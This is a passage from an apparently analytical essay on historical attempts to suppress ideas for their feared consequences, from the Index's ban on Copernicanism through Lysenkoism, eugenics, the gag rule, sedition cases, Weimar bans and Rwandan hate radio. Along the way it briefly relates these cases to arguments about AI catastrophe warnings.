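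On 5 March the Congregation of the Index, the cardinals who banned books, issued a decree that condemned the doctrine both as "false" and as harmful, so that it might not "creep any further to the prejudice of Catholic truth". They suspended Copernicus's astronomical treatise until it was corrected, but completely banned Foscarini's book, which added only an argument that the theory was compatible with the Bible. If the cardinals had been worried only about error in astronomy, they would have had more reason to ban Copernicus's book.

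The difference makes sense if the cardinals feared for the Church's authority over scripture. Protestants had claimed for a century that individuals could interpret the Bible for themselves, and McMullin argues that Copernicans who reread biblical passages on their own authority looked dangerously similar to Protestants. Wolters attributes much of the decree to Bellarmine's emphasis on authority against the Reformation. The Church also tried dampening. The Tuscan ambassador reported that he and several cardinals had urged Galileo to hold his opinion quietly and not work so hard to make others share it. Their advice was no less sensible because Galileo was right.

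When the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, the judges described the earlier ban as an effort to root out "a doctrine so pernicious," according to the text reproduced by Famous Trials.

The corrections to Copernicus finally appeared in 1620. An internal report had advised the cardinals to keep the book because the Church needed astronomy for its calendar, and to rewrite statements about the Earth's motion as hypotheses. For example, "On the demonstration of the three-fold motion of the earth" became "On the hypothesis" of that motion. The historian Owen Gingerich, in *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* (1981), examined nearly every surviving sixteenth-century copy to see who had obeyed. Of about 400 copies in Europe, 33 carried the changes. By tracing where the books had been in 1620, he estimated that owners or inspectors had altered about 60% of those in Italy, but few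 elsewhere and none in Spain or Portugal. Galileo struck out the passages in his own copy so lightly that they remained readable. SpaceNews reported that the finished census covered 601 copies and confirmed the pattern.

Gingerich thought the ban mainly gave Copernicus publicity. A correspondent in Venice did assure the astronomer Johannes Kepler that a ban would make Italians read his work more attentively, and the Venetian lawyer Paolo Sarpi warned in 1616 that suspending a book the whole world had seen would cause puzzlement, as the Vatican Observatory (2016) recounts. But the census records only marks on pages, so it can't show how many people read the book or decided not to write one of their own. Estimating the Index's effects on publishing requires other data.

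Gingerich blamed Galileo's trial, rather than the corrections, for destroying creative science in Italy for several generations. That overstates the damage, since Marcello Malpighi and Francesco Redi did important biology there within a few decades, but physics and astronomy were more exposed to censorship. The harm that Bellarmine feared is hard to find. The Church took Copernicus off the Index in 1835, and Catholics have since accepted both that the Earth moves and that the Church has authority over doctrine. Literal reading of the Bible did decline, but geology and historical scholarship also contributed to that.

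### Evolution in American schools

Three centuries after Foscarini, William Jennings Bryan, a former US secretary of state and three-time presidential candidate, led a campaign against teaching that humans descend from other animals. In *In His Image* (1922) he called Charles Darwin's hypothesis groundless and absurd, and added that a groundless hypothesis "would be unworthy of notice if it did no harm". He also wrote that accepting the doctrine would "of course, be obligatory" if anyone demonstrated it to be true.

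This is close to Bellarmine's position, and Bryan stated the reasoning behind it more openly. In *Mr. Bryan's Address to the Jury in the Scopes' Case* (1925), a speech he never delivered, he said that people might require less proof of evolution if its results were unimportant. Put formally, if accepting an idea does good *B* when it is true and harm *H* when it is false, one should accept it only when its probability *p* satisfies

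*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

If acting on a false claim would do as much harm as acting on a true one would do good, the threshold for acting is 50%. If the harm would be nineteen times the good, the threshold is 95%. Regulators rightly reason this way when they decide whether to approve a drug. But the rule concerns when to act on a claim, and a high threshold is not evidence that the claim is false. The rule also covers only the harm that comes from being wrong. Most of the harms Bryan described would follow from belief in evolution whether or not evolution had happened, so demanding stronger proof would not prevent them.

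His address made five charges against evolution: that it contradicted the biblical account of creation, led students to atheism, diverted attention from pressing problems to trifling speculation, discouraged social reformers, and would return humanity to a struggle of tooth and claw. Only the first was about truth. The complaint about diverted attention has the same weakness as Ball's objection to talk of AI-caused extinction.

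Bryan's evidence that evolution bred militarism came largely from two books, as NCSE's *What If?* explains. In *Headquarters Nights* (1917) the biologist Vernon Kellogg described conversations with German officers in occupied France and Belgium, who justified the war as a struggle for existence between nations. Benjamin Kidd's *The Science of Power* (1918) claimed to trace historical links between Darwinism and German militarism. The historian George Webb, in a later part of *What If?*, says Bryan missed both authors' observation that the Germans had misinterpreted Darwin. Kellogg himself thought the officers had corrupted the theory, according to Cain, in *Darwinism or Militarism?*

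The misreading does not refute Bryan's point, because an idea can do harm through people who misunderstand it. In a passage quoted by History Is Now Magazine, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who opposed creationism, agreed that people had widely portrayed Darwinism as a defence of war and domination. But the example of Kellogg's officers shows only that Darwinism served as a justification. European states had fought one another for centuries without it, and officers who wanted a war could have found another justification. The link Bryan drew to Friedrich Nietzsche was weaker still. He treated Nietzsche's philosophy as the logical conclusion of Darwinism, although Nietzsche wrote a passage headed "Anti-Darwin".

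Bryan cited survey figures to argue that evolution was causing students to lose their faith. The psychologist James Leuba had questioned students at nine colleges and found that 15% of first-year students had given up Christian beliefs, compared with 30% of third-year students and 40 to 45% of the men who graduated. Leuba surveyed different students at each stage rather than following the same students through college. He attributed the change to the influence of their cultured teachers, of whom biologists were a small part. Bryan also cited Darwin's own gradual turn to agnosticism. Students did lose faith while the idea of evolution was spreading, but these figures can't separate the effect of learning about evolution from that of the rest of a college education.

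In 1925 Tennessee forbade publicly funded schools to teach any theory that denied the biblical story of human creation and held that humans descended from a lower order of animals. Teachers could still cover evolution in other species. William Jennings Bryan insisted that the law did not restrict freedom of speech, because it applied to public employees' work and they could say what they liked outside it. The law still suppressed the idea, since students would otherwise have heard it in class. The state prosecuted a teacher, John Scopes, and a jury convicted him. *The End of the Monkey War*, published in Scientific American in February 1969, noted that the last antievolution law of any consequence had fallen only three months earlier.

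Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed what students read. Grabiner and Miller (1974), in *Effects of the Scopes Trial*, concluded that publishers had downgraded evolution almost unnoticed. Ladouceur (2008), in *Ella Thea Smith and the lost history of American high school biology*, challenged their account, which later histories had built on. Both sides can find support in Truman Moon's widely used textbook *Biology for Beginners*. The 1933 edition no longer contained the word "evolution", but its pages on the subject, now labelled "racial development", had increased from 17 in 1921 to 68. Moon had replaced the book's portrait of Darwin with one of Louis Pasteur in 1924, a year before the trial. Students using another 1933 textbook, quoted in NCSE's *Genetics and Genesis*, read that biologists accepted evolution as a fact.

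Moon's publisher removed the word "evolution" entirely, but the number of pages covering the subject quadrupled. Neither measure shows how much the campaign suppressed, because nobody knows what Moon would have written without it. The date of the Pasteur portrait doesn't rule out the campaigners' influence, since they were active well before the Scopes trial. Adam Shapiro's book *Trying Biology* (2013) dates the pressure from the early 1920s, and a reviewer quoted by Powell's credits him with showing that it had a profound effect on how textbooks presented evolution. The most defensible conclusion is that publishers relabelled and softened the subject more than they removed it, though a student who learned about "racial development" may not have realized that this was Darwin's theory.

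### Genetics in the Soviet Union

From the mid-1930s the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko attacked genetics. He claimed that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings, so farmers could remake crops quickly by changing their growing conditions. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's most distinguished plant geneticist, and he died in prison in 1943.

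Lysenko's side said genetics was false, useless and politically dangerous. They called it useless because geneticists studied fruit flies while the country needed wheat, and dangerous because a theory of fixed heredity suited racists and fascists. Only the charge of danger was an objection to the idea's social consequences, and it was not absurd in the decade when the Nazis were sterilising people in the name of heredity. But Lysenko's own belief that organisms inherit acquired characteristics was open to a similar objection. The Soviet geneticist Yuri Filipchenko had pointed out in the 1920s that if people inherited such characteristics, workers and peasants would carry the damage of centuries of poverty. Lysenko's theory could therefore be used to justify class prejudice at least as well as genetics could. The dispute illustrates Mill's claim that an idea's usefulness is itself a matter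 of opinion.

For a time, scientists could still answer in print. A researcher repeated Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, in which about three-quarters of certain offspring should show the dominant form of a trait, and reported that her families of plants departed from this ratio. Kolmogorov published a reply in 1940, which a commenter under *Kolmogorov Complicity* recalls. Small families vary by chance alone. In a family of *n* plants, the expected number of dominant plants is 3*n*/4, with a standard deviation of √(3*n*/16). For 48 plants, the expected number is 36 and the standard deviation is 3, so even if Mendel was exactly right, about a quarter of such families would have fewer than 33 dominant plants or more than 39. Kolmogorov showed that the reported deviations were about as large as Mendel's law predicted, and that the experiment had therefore confirmed the law. Lysenko answered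 that mathematics had no authority over biology.

Open argument over genetics ended in August 1948, at a session of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences where several geneticists defended their field. On the last day Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report, and three of his opponents recanted before the session closed. Stalin had edited the report. The historian Kirill Rossianov studied the draft and found that Stalin had struck out a passage on the class character of all science, asking in the margin about mathematics. Stalin apparently wanted genetics condemned as wrong, not merely as bourgeois, so this is a poor example of a government banning an idea for its effects while admitting it was true.

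Soviet universities then dismissed geneticists, withdrew textbooks and destroyed stocks of laboratory flies. The often-repeated figure of about 3,000 dismissed biologists is hard to verify. The suppression must have stopped nearly all teaching of genetics inside the country for some years, but it stopped almost none abroad, where James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Some Soviet genetics survived in institutes run by physicists, whom the state needed for nuclear weapons. In 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko, but he kept much of his influence until Nikita Khrushchev fell in 1964.

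Soviet farmers were given Lysenko's methods without the controlled trials that would have shown that they didn't work. He held that plants of the same species don't compete, so foresters sowed trees in dense clusters, many of which died. Chinese officials imposed close planting of crops for similar reasons during the Great Leap Forward. Historians disagree about how much these methods added to famines whose main causes were collectivisation and the seizure of grain. Critics could still have reduced the harm had they been free to speak, and it fell on people who had no part in the scientific dispute.

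### Eugenics and race science

The textbook Scopes taught from, George Hunter's *A Civic Biology*, ranked the races with whites at the top and recommended stopping supposedly unfit families from having children. In his address, Bryan complained about the book's diagram of the animal kingdom but didn't mention those pages. He did attack "scientific breeding", in which "a few supposedly superior intellects, self-appointed" would direct other people's mating, and he saw its danger more clearly than many biologists of his day.

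The history of eugenics, the programme to improve humanity by controlling who reproduces, is the best historical argument for taking an idea's effects seriously. Francis Galton named it in 1883, and it spread through universities, schools and popular books with little censorship. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. The historian Paul Lombardo later established that Carrie Buck, the woman in the case, had become pregnant through rape, and that her daughter, whom officials judged defective, later made her school's honour roll. Doctors in more than thirty states sterilised over 60,000 people, many of them against their will or without their knowledge. Germany's law of July 1933, which drew substantially on an American model statute, led to about 400,000 forced sterilisations.

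The factual claims behind the laws were largely wrong. Many eugenicists treated "feeblemindedness" as a single condition caused by one recessive gene, which a child must inherit from both parents. Even if that had been so, sterilisation would have worked slowly. Let *q* be the frequency of the gene, so that *q*² is the share of people affected. If no affected person has children, then after *n* generations the frequency is

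*qₙ* = *q* ÷ (1 + *nq*)

If 1% of people have a recessive condition (*q* = 0.1) and none of them have children, it takes about 22 generations for the rate to fall to one in 1,000 and 90 for it to fall to one in 10,000, because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published this argument in 1917, ten years before *Buck v. Bell*, but it did not stop the sterilization laws. R. A. Fisher, a statistician and committed eugenicist, pointed out that the same equation gives a fall of about 17% in the first generation, which he thought well worth having. The two men agreed on the algebra but disagreed about whether the reduction was large enough to matter, and neither calculation could establish whether the state had any right to sterilize Carrie Buck.

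The history of eugenics is awkward for anyone who trusts refutation to prevent harm, but it is not clear that suppression would have done better. In 1910 the people with the power to silence an idea in American science were mostly sympathetic to eugenics, and a censor chosen from among them would probably have targeted its critics. Eugenics also spread freely in Britain, where the movement began, yet Parliament rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931 after opposition from Catholics and the labour movement. This suggests that laws limiting what doctors may do to people address the harm more directly than censorship does.

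The Soviet government shut down the Russian eugenics movement around 1930. In the later 1930s it closed the institute for medical genetics in Moscow and shot the institute's director, Solomon Levit. Suppressing eugenics may have spared some people from sterilization, but Soviet medicine also lost much of its research on inherited disease, because officials who feared eugenics did not carefully separate it from human genetics.

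Few censors had tried to suppress race science before 1945, but it lost most of its standing after the war as people associated it with the Nazis. Geneticists renamed institutes and journals, although sterilisation under eugenic laws continued in parts of the United States and Scandinavia into the 1970s. Refutation, moral revulsion and professional caution all contributed to the loss of standing, and nobody has a good way to measure how much each mattered.

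In August 2022 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published an editorial titled *Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans*. It extended the ethics of research on human subjects to people who take no part in a study but whom its publication might harm, for instance by stigmatising their race, sex, religion or disability. The editors wrote that such harm might sometimes outweigh the benefit of publishing. They reserved the right to ask for changes and, in severe cases, to refuse or retract a paper. They also promised to use the guidance cautiously and to consult ethicists and advocacy groups where needed.

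Ethics committees offer a reasonable precedent, since they stop experiments that would harm participants too much, even if the results would be accurate. But a committee can usually tell what an experiment will do to a volunteer, whereas an editor has to predict how strangers will react to a finding, perhaps years later. The psychologist Steven Pinker said he would no longer review for the journal, publish in it or cite it, because readers could not know whether its editors had vetted papers for truth or for political acceptability. The writer Jonathan Rauch objected that the policy made editors gatekeepers for social justice.

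Pinker's objection has force. If a journal rejects some findings about group differences because of their direction, the ones it publishes lose part of their value as evidence, including those that show no difference, because readers don't know how many contrary papers the editors turned away. The same standard could also have led earlier editors to reject valuable research. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported that experts could not tell gay men from straight men by their psychological test results. Many respectable people at the time would have considered that finding harmful to society, but it helped to undermine the belief that homosexuality was an illness.

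The journal is one outlet among thousands, and an author it rejects can publish elsewhere, which limits both the damage its guidance can do and the protection it can offer. Kitcher, who shares the editors' worry, expected formal restrictions of this kind to be counterproductive. Nobody knows how many papers the guidance has stopped, because rejected manuscripts rarely become public and studies that researchers decided not to begin leave no manuscript. Future historians of this case will therefore lack the same evidence that historians of the Index lack.

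### Which objections would survive the idea's being true

The *Nature Human Behaviour* guidance is the clearest of these cases of objecting to research for its consequences rather than its falsity, because its editors accepted that harm could outweigh the value of sound research. The guidance is still partly about falsity, since it also covers papers that assume one human group is inherently superior to another. An objection to spreading eugenics can also be about consequences, because even accurate estimates of how far a trait is inherited could have given officials a pretext for sterilising people. The complaint about the single recessive gene, however, was about scientific error.

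Bryan objected to evolution as both false and harmful, but his claim about militarism did not depend on the theory being false, since officers can misuse a true theory as easily as a false one. The decree against heliocentrism also rested on both grounds, but more on falsity than Bryan's case did. The cardinals called the doctrine false, and Bellarmine would have yielded to a demonstration, but the harsher treatment of Foscarini is hard to explain without fear for the Church's authority. In the Soviet case, only the charge that genetics helped fascism did not depend on genetics being false. Stalin's editing and Lysenko's promises about wheat both did.

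People who fear an idea's consequences seldom believe the idea, so they usually call it both false and harmful and have little reason to separate the two complaints. The objection to consequences is clearest when it comes from someone willing to grant that the idea may be true. The cardinals who told Galileo to keep his opinion but stop trying to persuade others of it came closer to this than the consultants who judged it absurd.

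## Case histories from politics

Politicians who fear an idea often call it false, but they can also say openly that they worry about what it will lead people to do. When a postmaster in South Carolina held back pamphlets against slavery in 1835, his superior in Washington admitted that no law allowed this but refused to condemn him. The superior wrote that officials had a duty to obey the law but a "higher" one to their own communities.

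The four cases below point in different directions, and like the cases from science they can't show how often censorship works.

### Abolitionist writing, 1835 to 1844

In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society set out to mail about 175,000 items to the southern states, according to Providence College's *The Gag Rule and the Politics of Slavery* (2023). It addressed many of them to ministers, businessmen and public figures, hoping to persuade them that slavery was a sin. On the night of 29 July a mob in Charleston took the mail sacks from the post office and burned them. The postmaster, Alfred Huger, then removed anti-slavery papers from later deliveries himself, and the postmaster in New York promised to send no more until he heard from Washington, according to the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History*. Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, declined to condemn Huger.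 He also called the pamphlets' accounts of slavery exaggerated and false, according to USPS's *Amos Kendall*.

Critics of the abolitionists feared a slave revolt. Nat Turner's rebels had killed about 55 white people in Virginia four years earlier, and President Andrew Jackson thought the abolitionists were trying to stir up "the horrors of a servile war". The Society replied in a circular, quoted in Freeman's *Autograph Letter, signed on Printed Circular of the American Anti-Slavery Society*. It said the charge of being "incendiary" was true if the word meant publications that used arguments and facts to show that slavery was evil and should end at once.

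In the South, suppression largely worked. Although Congress rejected a bill to keep antislavery writing out of the mail and in 1836 made it illegal for postmasters to delay mail, abolitionists had given up the campaign by 1837, according to Wiecek's *Civil Liberties and the Antislavery Controversy*. A mob in Pendleton, South Carolina, was still burning antislavery mail in 1849. *Ablaze* (2022) describes that attack and the conversion of William Brisbane, a slaveholding minister who read abolitionist pamphlets, could not answer them, and freed most of the people he held. Slaveholders therefore had some reason to fear persuasion as well as revolt.

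The Society turned to Congress, which had clear power over slavery in the District of Columbia. In May 1836 the House of Representatives voted 117 to 68 to set aside every petition about slavery without printing or discussing it, a measure its opponents called the gag rule. Its sponsors said they wanted to restore "tranquility to the public mind". In January 1840 the House went further and refused to receive such petitions at all, but by only 114 votes to 108. Carpenter and Moore (2014), in *When Canvassers Became Activists*, counted the slavery petitions that survive in the House's records:

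| Years | Rule in force | Surviving petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | Set aside from May 1836 | 159 |
| 1837–39 | Set aside | 5,437 |
| 1839–41 | Refused from January 1840 | 1,601 |
| 1841–43 | Refused | 809 |
| 1843–45 | Refused until December 1844 | 665 |

The National Archives' *Petition of Amos A. Phelps and 31 others, citizens of Boston, Mass* describes this as a backfire, but the first figure is probably too low. *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics* (Jenkins and Stewart, 2003) reports two contemporary counts for the 1835–36 session alone. An unsympathetic House committee found 176 petitions with about 34,000 signatures, while abolitionists in Massachusetts claimed at least 500 petitions with 75,000 to 100,000 signatures. In May 1838 the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison put the past year's signatures to the House at 414,471, the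 sum of the figures for men and women in Reading Garrison's Letters' *Abolitionist Numbers*.

The movement was growing anyway. The Society had about 400 chapters in 1835 and 1,350 in 1838. If signatures had merely kept pace with chapters, the early totals of 34,000 to 100,000 would have grown to roughly 115,000 to 340,000. Garrison's total then implies a prevention rate between −22% and −260%. But much of the surge in signatures concerned a new issue, the proposal to annex Texas as slave territory. Although Providence College's breakdown by subject refers to petitions, it adds up to about 410,000, so it almost certainly counts signatures. Texas accounts for 182,000 of them and repeal of the gag rule for 32,000. Without the Texas signatures, the same calculation gives a prevention rate between 33% and −98%.

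So the rule may have backfired badly, or it may have held petitioning down a little while other events drove it up. Chapters are also a poor yardstick, because anger at the rule helped recruit members. Carpenter and Moore argue that the rule particularly angered women, who could not vote and had almost no way to take part in national politics except petitioning. But the sisters Sarah and Angelina Grimké were touring the North in the same months, urging women to collect signatures. The fall in petitioning after 1839 doesn't show that the stricter rule worked either, since the Society split in 1840 and some of its members put their effort into a new antislavery party.

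The gag rule's political effects are clearer than its effect on the number of petitions. Most white northerners cared little about the rights of slaves, but many cared about their own right to petition, and the rule let abolitionists argue that slavery threatened both. In *Causal inference and American political development* (2019), Jenkins and Stewart conclude that the rule backfired because northern Democrats who had supported it gave way to pressure from voters. The House repealed it in December 1844 by 108 votes to 80.

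No slave revolt as deadly as Turner's followed before the Civil War, but that doesn't prove the fear of revolt groundless, because the South had stopped most of the pamphlets. James Henry Hammond, the South Carolina congressman who first demanded that the House reject the petitions, also predicted disunion and civil war, and both came. But he had promised to "go home to preach, and if I can, to practice disunion." When the people predicting a harm are threatening to cause it, the prediction is a poor reason to silence someone else. Any estimate of the harm also depends on who is counted, and Hammond's left out more than two million enslaved people, who stood to benefit from abolition.

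### Anti-war speech, 1917 to 1919

Two months after the United States entered the First World War, Congress passed the Espionage Act, which punished obstructing recruitment or causing insubordination in the armed forces with up to twenty years in prison. The Sedition Act of May 1918 also made it a crime to use "disloyal" or "abusive" language about the government, the flag or the military. Federal prosecutors charged about 2,000 people under the two laws and convicted roughly half, and the Post Office barred dozens of newspapers from the mail.

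Charles Schenck, general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia, had about 15,000 leaflets printed for drafted men. They argued that conscription was involuntary servitude, which the Thirteenth Amendment forbids, and urged readers to petition for repeal of the draft law. The government did not show that any man had refused to serve because of them. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of evils that Congress had a right to prevent, and that a speaker could be guilty even if he failed to bring them about.

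Holmes compared Schenck to a man "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic". The comparison is weak because the man in the theatre is lying and the audience has no time to check, whereas Schenck believed his leaflet, and its readers had days to think it over and could consult a lawyer. The leaflet's legal argument was wrong in the sense that the Court rejected it in January 1918, five months after he sent the leaflet out. Its wider claim, that the war served the rich, was a political judgement that voters in a democracy have to be able to hear.

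Well over 300,000 men evaded the draft, but nobody knows how many had read anti-war literature, and the army still raised nearly three million conscripts. It is equally hard to tell how much the laws prevented. Eugene Debs, sentenced to ten years for a speech in Ohio, ran for president from his cell in 1920 and won about 914,000 votes, slightly more than he had won as a free man in 1912. But the electorate had grown, since women could now vote throughout the country, and his share had fallen from 6% to 3.4%. The Socialist Party had split in 1919 over the Russian Revolution, so the smaller share doesn't prove that repression worked.

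The courts took fifty years to narrow the standard. In November 1919 Holmes dissented when the Court upheld the conviction of Jacob Abrams and others for leaflets against American intervention in Russia, and insisted that the danger be immediate. Louis Brandeis gave the reason in 1927, writing that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is more speech, and only an emergency can justify repression. But the Court widened the standard in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld prison sentences for leaders of the Communist Party using a formula from the appeals judge Learned Hand. Under it, judges decided whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction.

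Hand's formula is nearly the same as the expected-harm term *qH* in the decision rule above. When the evil is as large as the violent overthrow of the government, even a remote chance of it can seem to justify prison. The formula also doesn't explicitly account for the possibility that the speaker is right about something.

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) set the present American standard for punishing advocacy of lawbreaking. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. It held that a state may punish such advocacy only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Schenck's leaflets would very probably have been protected under it. The standard is close to Mill's, except that Mill also required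 an overt act to follow.

### Nazi agitation and the German bans

People on both sides of arguments about censorship cite Weimar Germany. The state banned the Nazi Party after its failed coup of November 1923, and a court sentenced Adolf Hitler to five years for treason, of which he served less than nine months. After he resumed speaking in 1925, Bavaria forbade him to address public meetings, and Prussia and several other states followed. Bavaria lifted its ban in 1927 and Prussia in 1928. The police also banned the party's Berlin branch for eleven months from May 1927. Joseph Goebbels, who led the branch, founded the newspaper *Der Angriff* during that ban. The authorities suspended the paper thirteen times between late 1930 and the summer of 1932.

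The officials feared violence and another coup, and what followed was worse than they expected. They were right that the doctrine, which alleged a worldwide Jewish conspiracy, was false and harmful, but their censorship failed to contain it.

Critics of censorship say that the bans gave the Nazis publicity. The party put out a poster that showed Hitler gagged and called him the only man on Earth forbidden to speak in Germany. Hitler's government also inherited the emergency powers that earlier governments had used against the press, and within weeks of taking office in 1933 it used them to close opposition newspapers. Defenders of censorship reply that the bans were too weak to show whether censorship works. Hitler could speak in another state or to a closed meeting, other Nazis could speak anywhere, and most suspensions of newspapers lasted only days or weeks.

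The election results don't fully fit either account. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, while Prussia's ban was still in force, 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. If the bans made Hitler popular, the effect was slow to appear. But unemployment also rose from under 1.5 million to about 6 million, so the Nazis' gains after the bans ended may have had another cause. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert, in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (2018), compared changes in the vote where Hitler spoke with changes in similar places he did not visit. They found that his speeches had little effect except in one presidential run-off. Their method can't detect effects that spread through national newspapers or within the party, but their findings suggest that a longer speaking ban might not have reduced his vote by much.

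Radio may have mattered more. Before 1933 governments kept the Nazis off the air and broadcast news slanted against them. Maja Adena and colleagues, in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), found that the party gained fewer votes where more people could listen. Once Hitler controlled the stations, radio helped him. The early result is evidence partly for excluding the Nazis and partly for broadcasting against them, and the study can't separate their effects.

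Aryeh Neier, a civil libertarian whose family fled Nazi Germany, offered another explanation in *Defending My Enemy* (1979): the republic failed to punish political violence. The statistician Emil Gumbel had counted 354 political murders by the right between 1919 and 1922, of which 326 went unpunished. Judges who excused killers were unlikely to enforce speech laws vigorously, and prosecuting murder would not have required courts to judge political doctrines. This explanation seems to me better supported than either of the usual two, though it can't account for the part played by the Depression or by the conservatives who made Hitler chancellor.

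After the Second World War, the Allies dissolved the Nazi Party and forbade anyone to refound it. West Germany later banned the party's symbols, and in 1952 its Constitutional Court dissolved a successor, the Socialist Reich Party, a year after it won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony. Inciting hatred and denying the Holocaust are now also crimes in Germany. No openly Nazi party has come close to winning power there since.

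The bans clearly stopped organisations but at first did much less to change minds. In surveys by the American occupation authorities between 1945 and 1947, around half of respondents in their zone called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out. That view faded over decades of prosperity, as a new generation grew up. Total defeat had also discredited the party in a way that censorship could not. Britain never banned fascist doctrine, and its fascist leader Oswald Mosley won almost no support after the war, although he had started from a far weaker position. Supporters of the German law can fairly say that it kept committed Nazis from regrouping while many voters still sympathised, and opponents can say that it would have failed without the defeat and the recovery, but neither claim can be tested.

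### Hate radio in Rwanda, 1994

Between April and July 1994, Hutu soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had founded the year before, described Tutsi as cockroaches and accomplices of a rebel army, and during the killing it named people to hunt down. The claim that all Tutsi civilians were enemies was false. Researchers dispute how much of the killing the broadcasts caused.

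David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate this. A hill between a village and a transmitter can block the signal, so neighbouring villages often had very different reception for reasons unrelated to politics. He combined a map of predicted reception with the number of people prosecuted for genocide crimes in each of about 1,000 villages. In simplified form, he estimated

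ln(*participants*) = *β* × *reception* + controls + district effects

where *reception* is the share of the village that the signal reached. The controls included altitude, hilliness, population density and distance from the transmitter, and the district effects meant that he compared villages within the same small area. If nothing else that drove violence varied with the blocked signal, *β* measures the effect of the broadcasts.

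He attributed about 51,000 participants to the station, or roughly 10% of the total. The share was higher for organised militias. More of their violence came through spillovers, in which reception in one village increased participation in the villages around it, than through direct exposure. The figures are based on the number of people prosecuted, so the station's share of the deaths may differ.

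*What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), by the political scientist Scott Straus, had already challenged the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. Straus argued that RTLM's signal missed much of the countryside, that killing began in places the signal didn't reach, and that many of the most inflammatory broadcasts came after most of the killing was over. Most of the about 200 convicted perpetrators he had interviewed said that officials, neighbours and armed groups had recruited them face to face, and few named radio as the reason they took part. Straus thought that the station mainly emboldened hard-liners and helped them coordinate.

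Spillovers could explain some of the violence in villages without reception, since militias travelled. Interviews are also weak evidence about causes, because a prisoner may prefer to say that an official forced him. But the statistical estimate relies on predicted reception, not on records of who listened. If the 10% estimate is right, about 90% of participation would have happened without RTLM. That is compatible with Straus's view that radio was a secondary cause, though stopping the broadcasts could still have been worthwhile.

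Nobody stopped the broadcasts. In May 1994 American defence officials considered jamming the station from an aircraft but rejected the idea as ineffective and expensive, at about $8,500 per flight hour. Flying round the clock for 100 days would have cost about $20 million. Jamming would have prevented less than the full 10%, because it would have started late and organisers could have relied more on messengers. Even so, of the four cases, this one has the clearest argument for suppression, since the public would have lost almost nothing of value if the calls to murder had been silenced.

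### Doctrine and incitement

Mill argued that a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities may punish a man who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The difference is that nobody has time to answer the claim when it is made to the mob.

A brief suppression may also prevent immediate violence, but it does almost nothing to a doctrine. Silencing a radio station for a week may save people whom a militia would have found that week, even if everyone hears the message later. To contain abolitionism, southern states had to use vigilance committees and prison for a generation. John Barrett, a young man arrested in 1849 on suspicion of helping Brisbane distribute pamphlets, died while awaiting trial. A forecast of violence tonight is also easier to check than Hammond's forecast of ruin at some unknown date. And a ban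 on urging a mob to attack leaves everyone free to argue about slavery, conscription or the price of corn.

Doctrine and incitement are harder to tell apart when the doctrine prepares people for a later command. RTLM spent nine months teaching listeners to see their neighbours as enemies, so that by April a phrase such as "go to work" could be understood as an order to kill. In 2007 the appeals chamber of the international tribunal for Rwanda held that the station's broadcasts after 6 April were direct incitement to genocide, but did not find that the earlier ones were. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate can't show whether the earlier or later broadcasts did more damage, because the same villages could hear both. A strict rule of imminence would have protected the station until the killing started, and by then the people with the power to close it sided with the killers.

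The distinction also doesn't depend on whether the violence would be just. In 1829 David Walker, a free black writer in Boston, published an *Appeal* that defended violent resistance by slaves, which many people today would consider justified. A judge applying the incitement standard would ask only whether Walker meant to start a revolt at once and was likely to succeed. The German ban on Nazi organisations doesn't fit the distinction well either, because it stops people from building the means of violence long before anyone gives an order.

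The standard is hardest to uphold when the feared harm is very large but distant, as *Dennis* showed. Predicting that AI will kill everyone is a doctrine in this sense, even if a listener later turns violent, whereas urging a crowd to attack a laboratory tonight is incitement. Someone who thinks the prediction itself is too dangerous to spread has to rely on a longer chain of guesses about what listeners will do, and Jackson, Holmes and Hand all had trouble with such guesses.

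## Case histories of warnings and discoveries held back or played up

Suppressing a warning can bring about the harm it was meant to prevent. People who never hear about an epidemic, for example, may catch the disease because they took no precautions. Exaggerating a warning can also do harm, because people may take drastic measures against a danger that never arrives. Arguments about AI catastrophe carry both risks, so the cases below are closer parallels than the condemnation of Galileo or the prosecution of Schenck.

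### Influenza in American cities, 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 675,000 people in the United States. *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* reports that health authorities recognised it quickly and expected a virulent second wave, but also feared public panic. New York City's health commissioner, Royal Copeland, left schools and theatres open. He said he wanted to "keep down the danger of panic" and let people go about their business without constant fear, as *Environments, Behaviors, and Inequalities* recounts.

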